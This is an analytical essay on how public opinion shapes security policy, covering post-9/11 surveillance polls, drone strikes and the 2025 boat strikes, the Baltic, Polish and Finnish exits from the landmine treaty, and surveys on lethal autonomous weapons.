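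A failed attack could shift answers to the same question just as quickly in the other direction. In early November 2009, 40% said that the policies did not go far enough. On Christmas Day a passenger tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with explosives in his underwear, and in January the figure was 58%. By October 2010 it had fallen to 47%, so 11 points of the 18-point rise had disappeared within nine months. Only the bomber was seriously hurt, but the effect on opinion was comparable in size to that of Snowden's disclosures.

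In June 2015, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which stopped the NSA from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Phone companies kept the records, and the government could obtain specific ones with a court's approval. The law came more than 13 years after the Patriot Act and nearly 13 years after a clear majority had told Gallup that liberties should come first. Gallup's *Americans Still Say Liberties Should Trump Anti-Terrorism* notes that opinion had shifted long before Snowden and suggests that this may help explain the reform. The shift in opinion may have been necessary for the reform, but it had not been enough in the preceding years.

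Two other things had changed by 2015. People knew what the government was doing, and the section of the Patriot Act that the NSA had relied on was about to expire, so Congress had to vote on it. Congress had renewed the section at every earlier deadline, but in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that it had never authorised bulk collection, which made another simple renewal harder to defend. The reform was narrow and left the 2008 surveillance law in force. Disclosure, the court ruling and the expiry date restored only some of the earlier limits, at a time when answers to Pew's question leaned towards more security. Without the expiry date, opponents of the programme would have needed a majority to repeal it, and they had failed to get one in 2013.

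### Twenty years on

The share of Americans who thought it was sometimes necessary to give up rights and freedoms to fight terrorism fell from nearly two thirds in 2011 to 54% in 2015, and it was still 54% in August 2021, according to AP-NORC's *Civil liberties and security* (2021). Over that decade, Republicans went from being more likely than Democrats to hold this view to being less likely. The share of Republicans who held it fell from 69% in 2011 to 62% in 2015 and 46% in 2021, while the share of Democrats barely changed and was 64% in 2021.

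Republicans more likely changed their minds between 2015 and 2021 because of whom they thought the government would be watching than because of the war on terrorism. They had reacted to a change of president before. In Pew's polls, the share of Republicans who thought giving up liberties was necessary fell from 51% in 2007, under Bush, to 34% in 2009, under Obama. Gallup found in 2015 that Republicans had become more protective of liberties with Obama in office, while Democrats had become slightly less so. By 2021, Republicans had also spent years hearing Donald Trump accuse the intelligence agencies of spying on his campaign.

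Confidence that the government protects rights fell over the same period. AP-NORC's *Balancing Act* (2013) had already found a decline, and by 2021 only 43% thought the government was doing a good job of protecting the right to vote, down from 84% in 2011. If trust shapes the public's response to an attack as strongly as it did in 2001, such low trust would probably make the surge of support for new powers smaller and more partisan. Trust was also low before the rally of 2001, though, and the share of people who trusted the government doubled within weeks.

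## Drone strikes and targeted killing

Americans had argued about wiretaps and house searches for decades before al-Qaeda attacked, but armed drones, which crews fly remotely from a safe distance, were new, and the public had no settled view of them. In 2002 President Bush authorised the first known use of one to kill a terrorist, an al-Qaeda leader in Yemen, as Lushenko recounts in *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*. By late 2014 the United States had carried out 500 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. This practice is called *targeted killing*, the deliberate killing of a chosen person whom the attacker has not captured. The closest thing to an existing restraint on it was a ban on assassination from the 1970s.

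### The ban on assassination

In November 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church reported that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders. The agency's schemes against Fidel Castro of Cuba involved toxic cigars, exploding seashells and the Mafia. The committee declared that "short of war, assassination is incompatible with American principles" (National Security Archive, 2025). President Gerald Ford had tried to keep the report secret, but three months after it came out he signed an order forbidding government employees to take part in "political assassination". Later presidents issued similar orders.

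The public seemed to agree with the committee. In a Harris poll that December, 74% said the CIA had been wrong to work with the Mafia to try to kill Castro, and 9% disagreed. The mention of the Mafia probably contributed to that result. Plessey (1976), in *Poll Data Regarding the C.I.A*, warned George H. W. Bush, the incoming head of the agency, that many of Harris's questions invited negative answers and that public thinking on the subject was "extremely mercurial".

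Later polls support Plessey's view. In June 1993 the United States attacked Baghdad over an alleged Iraqi plot to kill former President Bush. In a Gallup poll taken just afterwards, 53% of Americans favoured killing the Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein, and 37% opposed it (Los Angeles Times, *Americans Favor Killing Saddam Hussein*). For much of the 1990s, the ban may have been stricter than public opinion.

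In Fox News polls, support for killing Saddam Hussein rose in a crisis, fell, and rose again after the much larger shock of 9/11. In December 1998, as American aircraft bombed Iraq, 51% said the United States should try to assassinate him. Support fell to 34% in early 2001, then rose to 50% that November, although Saddam had no part in the 9/11 attacks. By June 2002, as the Bush administration made its case against Iraq, it had reached 55%, according to Fox News' *Widespread Approval for Ousting Saddam* (2002).

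In September 2001, 67% of Americans favoured letting the CIA carry out assassinations abroad when pursuing suspected enemies, and 22% opposed it (Pew Research Center, 2001). In a Gallup poll on 5 and 6 October, 77% would allow the government to assassinate known terrorists, but only 52% would allow it to assassinate leaders of countries that harboured them (Gallup, *Impact of the Attacks on America*).

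Carlson's *Would Americans Fight Terrorism by Any Means Necessary?* reports that those figures had fallen to 65% and 37% by January 2005. Both declines are too large to be due to chance, but support for killing known terrorists fell by less than a sixth. Over roughly the same years, the share willing to see civil liberties violated fell by a third. Killing terrorists abroad did not restrict Americans' own rights, which may be why support for it fell less.

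The government could start killing terrorists without repealing the assassination ban. Congress had authorised military force within days of the September 11 attacks, and officials argued that killing an enemy in an armed conflict is not assassination. The Church Committee had condemned only killing "short of war".

### What the drone polls asked

Pollsters first asked about drone strikes in 2011, nine years after the first strike, according to Kreps in Good Authority. Most of the figures below come from Pew Research Center (2013), Davis and Newport's *In U.S., 65% Support Drone Attacks on Terrorists Abroad* (2013), and Scoblete's *American Support Drone Strikes on Foreigners, Not Americans* (2013). The Council on Foreign Relations collected the wording of several of the poll questions.

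| Poll | How the question described the targets | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, July 2012 | "extremists in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia" | 55% |
| Pew, February 2013 | the same | 56% |
| Fairleigh Dickinson University, published February 2013 | "people and other targets deemed a threat to the United States" | 75% |
| Gallup, March 2013 | "suspected terrorists" in other countries | 65% |
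| Associated Press and GfK, April 2015 | terrorists in general | about 60% |
| Pew, May 2015 | the same as in 2012 | 58% |

The 19-point gap between the Pew and Fairleigh Dickinson polls in February 2013 is far too large to be sampling error. Pew named three countries, which may have reminded people that the United States was not officially at war with any of them. Fairleigh Dickinson asked about strikes by the US military on people already "deemed a threat". Only the Pew polls can be compared over time, and their results hardly changed in three years.

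Support depended heavily on the target's citizenship and location. In the Gallup poll, 65% supported strikes on suspected terrorists abroad, but only 41% did if the suspects were US citizens. For strikes inside the United States, support was 25%, and 13% if the suspects were citizens. Each figure has a margin of error of six points because Gallup asked separate halves of its sample about strikes at home and abroad, but the differences are larger than that. A few weeks earlier, Senator Rand Paul had spoken for 13 hours to make the administration say whether it could use a drone against an American at home. Attorney General Eric Holder conceded that the president had no authority to kill an American on US soil who was not engaged in combat.

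The question about citizens abroad mattered in practice, because a strike in Yemen had killed American suspects in 2011. Fairleigh Dickinson found 24% in favour of killing citizens and 48% against. In the Associated Press poll of April 2015, nearly three quarters called it acceptable to kill an American abroad who had "joined a terror organization", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Reveals Widespread Support for US Drone Program 'That Doesn't Exist'* (2015). The rise of Islamic State may have hardened opinion between the two polls, but the wording of the later question also left no doubt about the target's guilt.

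In a February 2013 Pew Research Center poll, 53% of the public, and 42% of those who approved of drone strikes, were very concerned that the strikes endangered innocent civilians. Men approved of the strikes by 68% to 21%, and women by 44% to 31%.

### Civilians, law and allies

In Kreps's experiment on poll wording, raising doubts about targets and civilians cut support for the strikes by 23 to 25 points. These doubts correspond to two duties in the laws of war: distinction (telling fighters from civilians) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain). Some versions of the question also raised doubts about whether domestic or international law authorised the strikes, but this had no statistically significant effect.

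This is a very large effect for a survey experiment, and it depends on the pollster raising the doubt in the question. People who hear about civilian deaths in the news also hear the government's defence. The Associated Press began its April 2015 poll around the time Obama admitted that a strike in Pakistan had accidentally killed two hostages, yet only 13% of respondents opposed strikes on terrorists. Many people also weren't paying close attention. In March 2013, only 49% of Americans were following the drone story closely, compared with an average of 61% for other news events. Those who followed it closely were more supportive, partly because the others more often had no opinion.

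Kreps and Wallace (2016), in *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes*, made their survey more like a real debate by telling people who was making each argument. They surveyed about 2,000 American adults in September 2013. Some read a defence of the strikes by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers. Others read criticism from the United Nations or Human Rights Watch, and a comparison group read no argument. Each argument concerned the strikes' effectiveness, the sovereignty of the countries where they took place, or the protection of civilians.

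OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes* reports that criticism based on sovereignty or civilian protection lowered approval of the strikes by 6 to 8 points, whichever critic made it. Criticism of the strikes' effectiveness had about half that effect. The Joint Chiefs' arguments barely changed approval, perhaps because people already knew the official case. The study tested three speakers and three arguments against a comparison group, with only about 200 readers per version, so the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The finding therefore depends on several critical messages having similar effects, and it would be less secure if the comparison group happened to be unusually supportive.

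The two experiments seem to disagree about law, since authorisation had no clear effect in the first but sovereignty, which is also a legal matter, had one in the second. People may care less about whether a strike is formally authorised than about whether it wrongs someone, especially when a known organisation says it does. The effect of concern for civilians was about three times larger when the doubt was part of the question than when it came from a critic, whom respondents could discount.

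Lushenko tested whether approval by allies makes a strike seem more legitimate. In March 2021, 555 Americans read about a fictional country whose drone killed a terrorist and one civilian, and rated the strike's moral legitimacy from 1 to 10, with an average of 6.2. Strikes scored nearly a point higher when the country let allies approve them and used drones only as a battlefield tactic than when it acted alone. Allied approval raised scores much less for countries that made drones central to their national strategy, whose strikes scored about three quarters of a point lower. Respondents' general support for using force abroad made a difference of more than a point, so their prior attitudes mattered more than the rules in the story.

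Lushenko recruited the respondents through an online work platform, and they were younger, whiter and better educated than the country. Women rated the strikes slightly more legitimate than men did, the reverse of the gap in Pew's poll. The story's fictional countries, the sample or both may explain the difference.

A critic writing for OpenGlobalRights objected that Kreps and Wallace never compared drones with other ways of using force. Drones spare the attacker's soldiers, so people may support them because the alternative is sending troops. Sending troops into another country would raise many of the same legal problems. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the support for drones comes from a wish to avoid American deaths.

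Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany about their own government's retaliation for a fictional terrorist attack. In all three countries people preferred drone strikes to traditional military operations, as earlier research had found in the United States. Ethical and moral arguments lowered support for drones. Information about the reduced risk to soldiers had no significant effect, possibly because respondents already knew that drones have no pilot on board. The objection is therefore right that support for drones depends on the alternative, but ethical criticism still reduces that support.

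These results also help explain why Pew Research Center described American support in 2013 as "in stark contrast" to opinion in most other countries. People in those countries were judging American strikes, but when Europeans imagined strikes by their own governments after an attack on their own country, their preferences were similar to Americans'.

### How the rules changed

The government restricted drone strikes despite public approval. Obama at first allowed "signature strikes", in which operators targeted unidentified people whose activity looked like terrorism. In May 2013, two months after Gallup found 65% support, he adopted guidance that required near certainty that a strike would kill no civilians. Lushenko attributes the change to growing international criticism of harm to civilians in Pakistan, and reports that civilian deaths fell from about 13 a month to one or fewer.

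The new rules had no visible effect on support either. Pew found 56% approval three months before the guidance and 58% two years after it. Donald Trump replaced the guidance in 2017 with looser rules that no longer required a target to pose an imminent threat to Americans. Joe Biden tightened the rules in 2022 by requiring the president's approval for targets outside recognised war zones, and Trump relaxed them after returning to office in 2025. Presidents made all these changes by internal directive, without a vote in Congress, and kept the full texts secret at first, so most people could not have known which rules they were approving.

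Former CIA director Michael Hayden has said that no president can keep up a policy of targeted killing for long "without that broad popular support". The public did support the policy, under both strict and loose rules. People set an outer limit, such as no strikes on Americans in the United States, and left the details to officials.

### Strikes on boats since 2025

On 2 September 2025 the US military began destroying boats in the Caribbean, and later in the Pacific, that it said were smuggling drugs. By early December it had killed at least 87 people in 22 strikes. The Coast Guard had traditionally stopped such boats so that prosecutors could put the smugglers on trial. The White House said that the United States was at war with drug cartels and that courts have no role in armed conflict. This relied on the exception for war that the Church Committee had allowed. No attack like 9/11 had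 preceded the strikes, so the polls show how people respond when a government declares a state of war without such a shock.

In early October, 71% of voters told Harris that they supported destroying boats that smuggle drugs from South America (Washington Free Beacon, *Over 70 Percent of Americans Back Trump's Strikes on Drug-Smuggling Boats*). Within six weeks, an Ipsos poll found only 29% support for killing suspected traffickers without a judge or court (Reuters, *Just 29% of Americans support US military killing drug suspects*, 2025). The other polls in the table come from the Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025), Reuters (2025), YouGov (2025) and the *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2026), which YouGov conducted for the American Civil Liberties Union, an opponent of the strikes.

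| Poll | What the question mentioned | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, early October | Destroying boats that smuggle drugs | 71% | no figure |
| Reagan Institute, 23 October to 3 November | Military force against suspected traffickers | 62% | 36% |
| Ipsos, 7–12 November | Killing suspects without a judge or court | 29% | 51% |
| Ipsos, 3–8 December | Strikes without a court's authorisation | 34% | 48% |
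| YouGov, 5–8 December | Attacks on boats containing suspected smugglers | 48% | 41% |
| ACLU, 17–19 December | Nearly 90 deaths and no public evidence | 37% | 52% |

Question wording explains most of the spread. Harris described the boats as smuggling drugs, which implied that the people aboard were guilty. Support was lower when the question called the targets suspects, and lowest when it mentioned killing them without involving a court. YouGov's two December polls differ by 11 points in the direction Kreps's experiment predicts, although one sampled all adults and the other registered voters.

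The best evidence of real change comes from Napolitan News (2025), which repeated its question. The share of voters who said it was appropriate to fire on the boats fell five points between early September and late October, to 39%, while the share who wanted arrests instead rose four points. This small shift may be noise, but it gives no sign that support increased. In December, newspapers reported that a commander had ordered a second strike to kill two survivors. In YouGov's poll, 59% called killing survivors unjustified and 22% justified, yet support in the Ipsos poll was slightly higher than in November.

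Support for missile strikes fell only slightly when the ACLU poll offered an alternative. In the survey, 37% approved of the strikes. When later asked to choose between strikes and having the Coast Guard arrest suspects and put them on trial, 33% chose strikes and 67% chose arrest. It seems that most supporters did not back strikes only because they thought nothing else would work.

The parties were much further apart over the boat strikes than they had been over drones. In Gallup's 2013 poll, when leaders of both parties mostly agreed on drone policy, 79% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats supported strikes on suspected terrorists abroad. In YouGov's December 2025 poll, 86% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats approved of the boat strikes. Without a shared shock or agreement among leaders, the claim to be at war mainly persuaded the president's own party. That was enough for the campaign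 to continue, and in June 2026 the military killed three more people on a boat in the eastern Pacific, according to CBS News' *Latest U.S. strike on alleged drug boat kills 3 in eastern Pacific* (2026).

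## Landmines and cluster munitions after Russia's invasion of Ukraine

A government that has joined the treaty against landmines must leave it publicly before it can lawfully lay one, whereas American presidents could loosen the rules on drone strikes through a directive that few voters ever saw. Between June and August 2025, five countries near Russia gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. None of them was at war. They were responding to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which had begun more than three years earlier.

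### What the treaties forbid

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes near, so it can kill a soldier during a war or a farmer decades later. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to use, make, store or transfer these mines and requires them to destroy their stocks. It allows charges that a soldier detonates by pressing a button, and mines that only a vehicle can set off. The mine ban inspired the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG (2026). The 2008 convention forbids the same activities for shells, rockets and bombs that scatter many small explosives. Some of these explosives fail to go off on landing and lie on the ground much like mines.

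The landmine and cluster munition treaties don't let members make their promises depend on what an enemy does. Many countries that joined the Geneva Protocol reserved the right to use gas if it was used against them, but members of these two treaties promised never to use the weapons "under any circumstances" and could not attach reservations. If a government supports a ban only under certain conditions and those conditions no longer hold, it can lawfully abandon the ban only by leaving the treaty.

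Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty, quoted in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Finland*, sets out how a country can leave. It must explain its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council, then wait six months. If it is at war when the six months end, it remains a member until the war is over. The rule keeps countries bound by the ban when they are most tempted to break it. But it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave early, because a withdrawal begun after the invasion would not take effect until the war ended.

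### Five countries leave

Lithuania left first, withdrawing from the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, a step that Wareham and Lodenius (2025), in *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk*, call unprecedented. Mary Wareham works for Human Rights Watch and Laura Lodenius for the Peace Union of Finland, and both groups campaign against landmines. Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland had never joined the cluster munitions treaty.

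The same month, the defence ministers of the three Baltic states and Poland recommended leaving the mine ban as well, to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, announced on 1 April that his country also intended to leave. The Baltic states gave notice in June, Finland in July and Poland in August, and all five exits had taken effect by the end of February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, describes this as the largest number of departures from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

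The remaining members met in Geneva in December 2025 and expressed "regret" at the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this was too weak. Some delegations acknowledged the departing countries' security concerns, while others said mines had no military value that could justify the harm. The treaty still has 162 members, since Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined as the others left.

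### How Finland joined and left

Finland helped negotiate the mine ban but took until 2012 to join it. Mines had always been part of its defence plans, and in 2007 its defence minister listed the country's three main security challenges as "Russia, Russia and Russia". For a master's thesis, *The Norm Against Anti-Personnel Landmines*, Elenius (2012) examined a decade of parliamentary debates to find out why Finland gave up mines anyway. Left-wing parties came to believe that mines were wrong on humanitarian grounds. Right-wing parties gave in mostly because of pressure from other countries, as laying mines no longer seemed fitting for a developed Western state and member of the European Union. Elenius concludes that both changes were necessary for Finland to join.

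If that is right, part of the Finnish parliament accepted the ban without sharing the norm behind it, and its support depended on what similar countries did. In March 2025 four nearby countries said they would leave the treaty, and Orpo made his announcement two weeks later. Their decision removed much of the peer pressure that had persuaded the right-wing parties to accept the ban. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the Finnish armed forces had already been studying the question.

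Finland had destroyed more than a million mines by August 2015 and kept about 16,000 for training, which the Ottawa Convention permits. It had taken 15 years to join the treaty but took less than three months to decide to leave. The government decided to withdraw on 1 April 2025, based on a report by the armed forces and work by officials, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Government proposal on withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention submitted to Parliament* (2025). It published a draft bill for comment on 17 April and sent the final version to parliament on 28 May. In June, parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave, according to Eye on the Arctic's *Finland’s lawmakers vote to leave land mine treaty; boosts defenses against Russia*. The withdrawal took effect on 10 January 2026.

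### The military case and the reply

The foreign affairs committee of the Finnish Parliament (2025) argued that the war in Ukraine had shown that mines still work, particularly against an army that attacks with massed infantry, as Russia's does. Finland has a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia and relies on conscripts. The defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, called mines cheap, reliable, easy for conscripts to use and well suited to the terrain. The committee noted that the United States wanted European countries to take more responsibility for their own defence. The defence committee pointed out that Russia had never joined the mine-ban treaty and was using mines widely.

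The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replied that Finland's own military had repeatedly said in recent years that it did not need these mines (ICBL (2025)). Aino-Kaisa Pekonen, who led the Left Alliance's members of parliament, made the same point and added that the foreign ministry had also opposed leaving. Finland had spent heavily on replacements. The Finnish company Insta, for example, has developed a drone-carried charge that explodes only when an operator presses a button. Wareham and Lodenius think the governments mainly wanted to show that they would do anything to defend themselves. They warn that the mines may hurt Finns more than invaders, and note that Finland and Poland are still clearing explosives from the Second World War.

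The military's earlier statements are the critics' best evidence, but they don't prove that its new view was a pretext. The war in Ukraine was the first large one between modern armies in Europe since the mine ban, and it gave officers a reason to reconsider. Operator-triggered charges work only where a soldier is watching, so they cannot fully replace mines on such a long border. Linnainmäki (2025), of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, accepted that other weapons had replaced mines but still called leaving the mine ban a necessary response to Russia. Outsiders cannot fully check the military's reasoning because the government kept some of its studies secret.

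Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 84% of them civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). That was about 10% more than the 6,279 recorded the year before. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. But withdrawals from the treaty had little to do with it, because the first took effect only in the last days of 2025 and half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria. Syria accounted for most of the increase, as people returned to mined areas after the fall of the Assad government. Mines still kill far fewer people than they did in the 1990s, about a sixth as many according to Erkki Tuomioja's *Keskustellaan miinoista ilman leimakirvestä*. Tuomioja was Finland's foreign minister when it joined the treaty, and he opposed leaving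 it.

Most of the damage the exits may cause is still to come. Finland, Lithuania and Poland all plan to produce mines, and by November 2026 the Finnish and Polish plans were for millions of them, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). The mine ban campaign fears that other countries will conclude from the exits that the treaty "only has value in peacetime". The Finnish foreign affairs committee called leaving a humanitarian treaty exceptional and accepted that Finland's exit would make a worldwide ban harder to achieve.

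Ministers in all five countries openly defended landmines. Iraq never openly defended poison gas in the 1980s, so the norm against mines is probably weaker than the norm against gas.

### Ukraine and American weapons

Ukraine belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty and cannot leave it while it is fighting Russia. In July 2025 it told the other members that it was suspending the treaty instead. Landmine Monitor (2025), the mine ban campaign's annual report, calls this unlawful. At a December meeting that Ukraine did not attend, the members agreed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation".

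Ukraine had probably broken the ban well before then. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), Ukraine is still investigating reports that its forces used mines in and around Izium in 2022, when Russian troops held the city. Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) reports signs of new Ukrainian use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones, although the extent was unclear. The next year's Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine had been using mines. Russia, which never joined the treaty, has used more than a dozen types of mine and caused thousands of civilian casualties.

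Some of Ukraine's mines came from the United States. President Joe Biden agreed to send them in late 2024, as an exception to his own policy. The treaty bans these "non-persistent" mines too, although they are designed to destroy themselves after hours or days, and some fail to do so. The United States never joined the treaty because it wanted to keep mines for the defence of South Korea, but it had largely kept to the ban for two decades. It had made no new mines, used them in a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002 and transferred none of the prohibited types until it supplied Ukraine. In December 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, dropped Biden's restrictions and let commanders decide where to lay non-persistent mines.

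Biden had already sent cluster munitions in July 2023, when Ukraine was running short of artillery shells. The United States, Ukraine and Russia had not joined the 2008 treaty, so the transfer broke no treaty commitment of their own. Several American allies that had joined restated their opposition to the weapons but continued to support Ukraine. An attempt in the US House of Representatives to block the transfers failed. The American public's aversion to these weapons also seems mild, since in the 2026 survey by Allison and colleagues the penalty for using cluster munitions was about a quarter of the penalty for using nuclear weapons.

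### Did governments ask the public?

Polls of ordinary Finns about landmines, from before or after the invasion, are hard to find, so there is too little evidence to trace how far opinion moved, or when. For the years before 2022, the closest substitute is a survey of army officers. The officers' union, Upseeriliitto (2025), recalled telling parliament in 2011 that 86% of members who answered its survey thought the treaty weakened the country's defence. Officers know more about mines than most people, but the ban also deprived them of a weapon, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public thought.

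The best sign of public pressure is a citizens' initiative to leave the treaty, which reached parliament after collecting more than 50,000 signatures, according to The European Correspondent's *We want our mines back*. The signatories, just under 1% of Finland's population, included prominent figures in foreign and defence policy. The initiative shows that leaving had committed supporters outside the government, but not that most Finns agreed with them.

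Politicians' views are much clearer. Of the 117 members of parliament who answered a survey by the broadcaster Yle, 91 wanted to leave the Ottawa Convention, 12 did not and 14 could not say, according to UNITED24 Media's *Finnish government moves to reinstate anti-personnel mines to boost defense capabilities*. The political debate had begun when the head of the armed forces asked for one. The Greens opposed leaving, while the Social Democrats and the Centre Party looked to the military's assessment, according to Suomenmaa's *Ottawan sopimuksesta irtaantuminen ei ole läpihuutojuttu*. Anyone in Finland could comment on the draft bill, but only 42 organisations and six private individuals did. Public authorities, companies and security associations supported leaving, and most campaign groups opposed it, according to a summary of the comments by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs (2025).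 The peace research organisation SaferGlobe complained in its *Statement on the Finnish government proposal to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention* (2025) that the government had made up its mind before any proper democratic debate.

In Finland, the armed forces and politicians moved first, and the government hardly consulted the public. The size of the vote suggests that members of parliament did not expect voters to punish them for supporting withdrawal. The public's silence most likely meant consent, but it could also mean that many people had no firm opinion. Wareham and Lodenius say that the Baltic states and Poland also had little public discussion of how their armies would use the mines. They were campaigning against the withdrawals, but the speed of the process supports their claim.

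Finns still object to some weapons. In a spring 2026 survey of 3,141 people, 71% thought that spheres of influence among great powers had already replaced the rules-based international order, according to the University of Helsinki's *Finns expect decision-makers to clear tensions in the international system*. While 54% supported taking part in NATO's nuclear exercises, only 22% would accept nuclear weapons on Finnish soil. People may well judge nuclear weapons differently from landmines because nuclear weapons would belong to an ally and could make Finland a target, whereas the Finnish army would control its own mines.

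Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in both treaties. In April 2025 its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, publicly regretted Finland's decision to leave the mine treaty. Polls on mines are as hard to find for Norway as for Finland, so this comparison is of the two governments, not of public opinion. Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, which makes mines less useful to it. Its reputation is also more closely tied to the bans, because diplomats adopted the mine treaty in Oslo in 1997 and governments signed the cluster munitions treaty there in 2008.

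Sweden has stayed in the mine ban, while Finland, with which it works closely on defence, has left. *Vapnet som splittrar* (Kruusmägi and Johansson Kauppi, 2026), a student thesis, describes the resulting legal mismatch. The treaty also forbids its members to help others do what it bans, so Swedish soldiers fighting beside Finns could not lawfully help them lay mines.

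## Autonomous weapons: support when a rival builds them

Governments that feel threatened have no treaty on lethal autonomous weapons to leave, as Finland and its neighbours left the mine ban. So far, the only restraints are public opposition, a campaign for a ban, and the rules that armies set for themselves. Researchers have surveyed that opposition since 2013, mostly in countries at peace. They have usually asked people to suppose that a rival is building the weapons too, rather than studying opposition during a war.

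### Carpenter and Horowitz

Opinion polls entered this debate through international law. The Martens Clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague conference, protects people in situations that treaties do not cover by appealing to the "dictates of the public conscience". In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch cited the clause in arguing for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. Campaigners could say the law was already against such weapons if most people found them abhorrent, and Carpenter set out to check whether most people did.

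Carpenter added questions to a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans and published the results on the blog Duck of Minerva (2013). In the survey, 55% opposed letting machines make lethal targeting decisions, including nearly 40% who were strongly opposed. Another 26% were in favour, only 10% strongly, and 18% were not sure. On a separate question, 53% supported the new campaign for a ban. Asked to explain their answers, many of those who were unsure wrote that they would rather be cautious until they knew more, while supporters of the weapons most often said they would protect American troops.

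Carpenter stressed that people with military experience were even more opposed, at 73% of active-duty personnel and 63% of veterans. This is weak evidence, because active-duty troops make up about half a percent of American adults, so a sample of 1,000 probably contained only a handful of them. It would have contained perhaps 90 veterans, too few to show that their opposition differed from the public's 55%.

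Horowitz's experiment, published in 2016, started from a version of Carpenter's question. Without any prompting, 48% of his respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 38% supported them, though his sample was not nationally representative. Support rose when he described the weapons favourably or said that other countries were already developing them. In a later lecture, reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that people's moral qualms went away once they heard that America's adversaries were building and deploying the technology.

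Carpenter objected that Horowitz had prompted people in only one direction. On Duck of Minerva, she also compared his method to asking about torture by describing a ticking bomb and assuming that torture works. She argued that some people will say yes to such a question, but that most Americans kept opposing torture through the Bush years even when surveys framed it that way, and that this persistence shows a public conscience. The comparison supports her case less than it seems to, because acceptance of torture in Pew's polls had grown to a majority by 2011.

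Horowitz replied on the same blog that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He wanted to know how people who had hardly thought about the weapons would respond when politicians made a case for them. He had told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than others, but he had not described them as worse, because Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed. If favourable descriptions had failed to raise support, he wrote, that would have been unusually strong evidence of a norm. He also pointed out that someone who dislikes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones, so a plain question cannot show whether people object to the autonomy itself.

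In the comments, Carpenter answered that the Martens Clause concerns what people think is moral, whereas Horowitz's questions asked them to consider only military need. She is right about the clause, but a government at war would talk about little except military need, and Horowitz's last point is hard for her to answer. Opponents in her survey tended to cite moral principles, which helps her case, but people who object to war in general would cite them too.

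### American opinion since 2013

In 2018 Ipsos polled people in 26 countries on the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. Human Rights Watch (2019), which commissioned the poll, took the result as a sign that the public expected governments to act. The American figures appear below beside those of Carpenter, Horowitz and Gallup.

| Survey | What it asked about | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
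| Carpenter, 2013 | Machines making lethal targeting decisions | 26% | 55% |
| Horowitz, published 2016 | A version of Carpenter's question, without prompts | 38% | 48% |
| Ipsos, 2018 | Use in war | 24% | 52% |
| Gallup, 2025 | The United States developing them | 39% | 48% |
| Gallup, 2025 | The same, if other nations develop them first | 53% | 32% |

About half of Americans have opposed autonomous weapons in every poll that asked without adding context. Support has varied more, from 24% to 39%. At least part of that range comes from the wording, since Ipsos asked about using the weapons and Gallup about developing them. Some people may want their country to have a weapon but not use it.

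Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025. When it asked them to suppose that other nations had developed autonomous weapons first, opposition to American development of them fell from 48% to 32%. Strong support roughly doubled to 25%, according to Axios. Since about a third were still opposed, Horowitz's remark that the qualms go away is too strong.

In 1945, many American opponents of gas said they would accept its use only if Japan used it first. The condition that changed answers to Gallup's question was much easier to meet, because another country only had to develop the weapon. Most respondents probably expected that already, since 87% in the same survey said that foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to attack the United States with AI within twenty years, as Vigers and Lall report. Mentioning foreign AI weapons still changed people's answers. Opposition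 to autonomous weapons therefore depends partly on people not thinking about rivals, and in a war they are likely to think about them.

The University of Maryland's surveys brief people before asking for their verdict, and also record how convincing they find each side's arguments. In the summer of 2025, 1,202 adults considered whether the United States should work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that it could give enemies an advantage, while 74% to 81% found the arguments in favour convincing. Overall, 74% supported the treaty, seven points fewer than in March 2024, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

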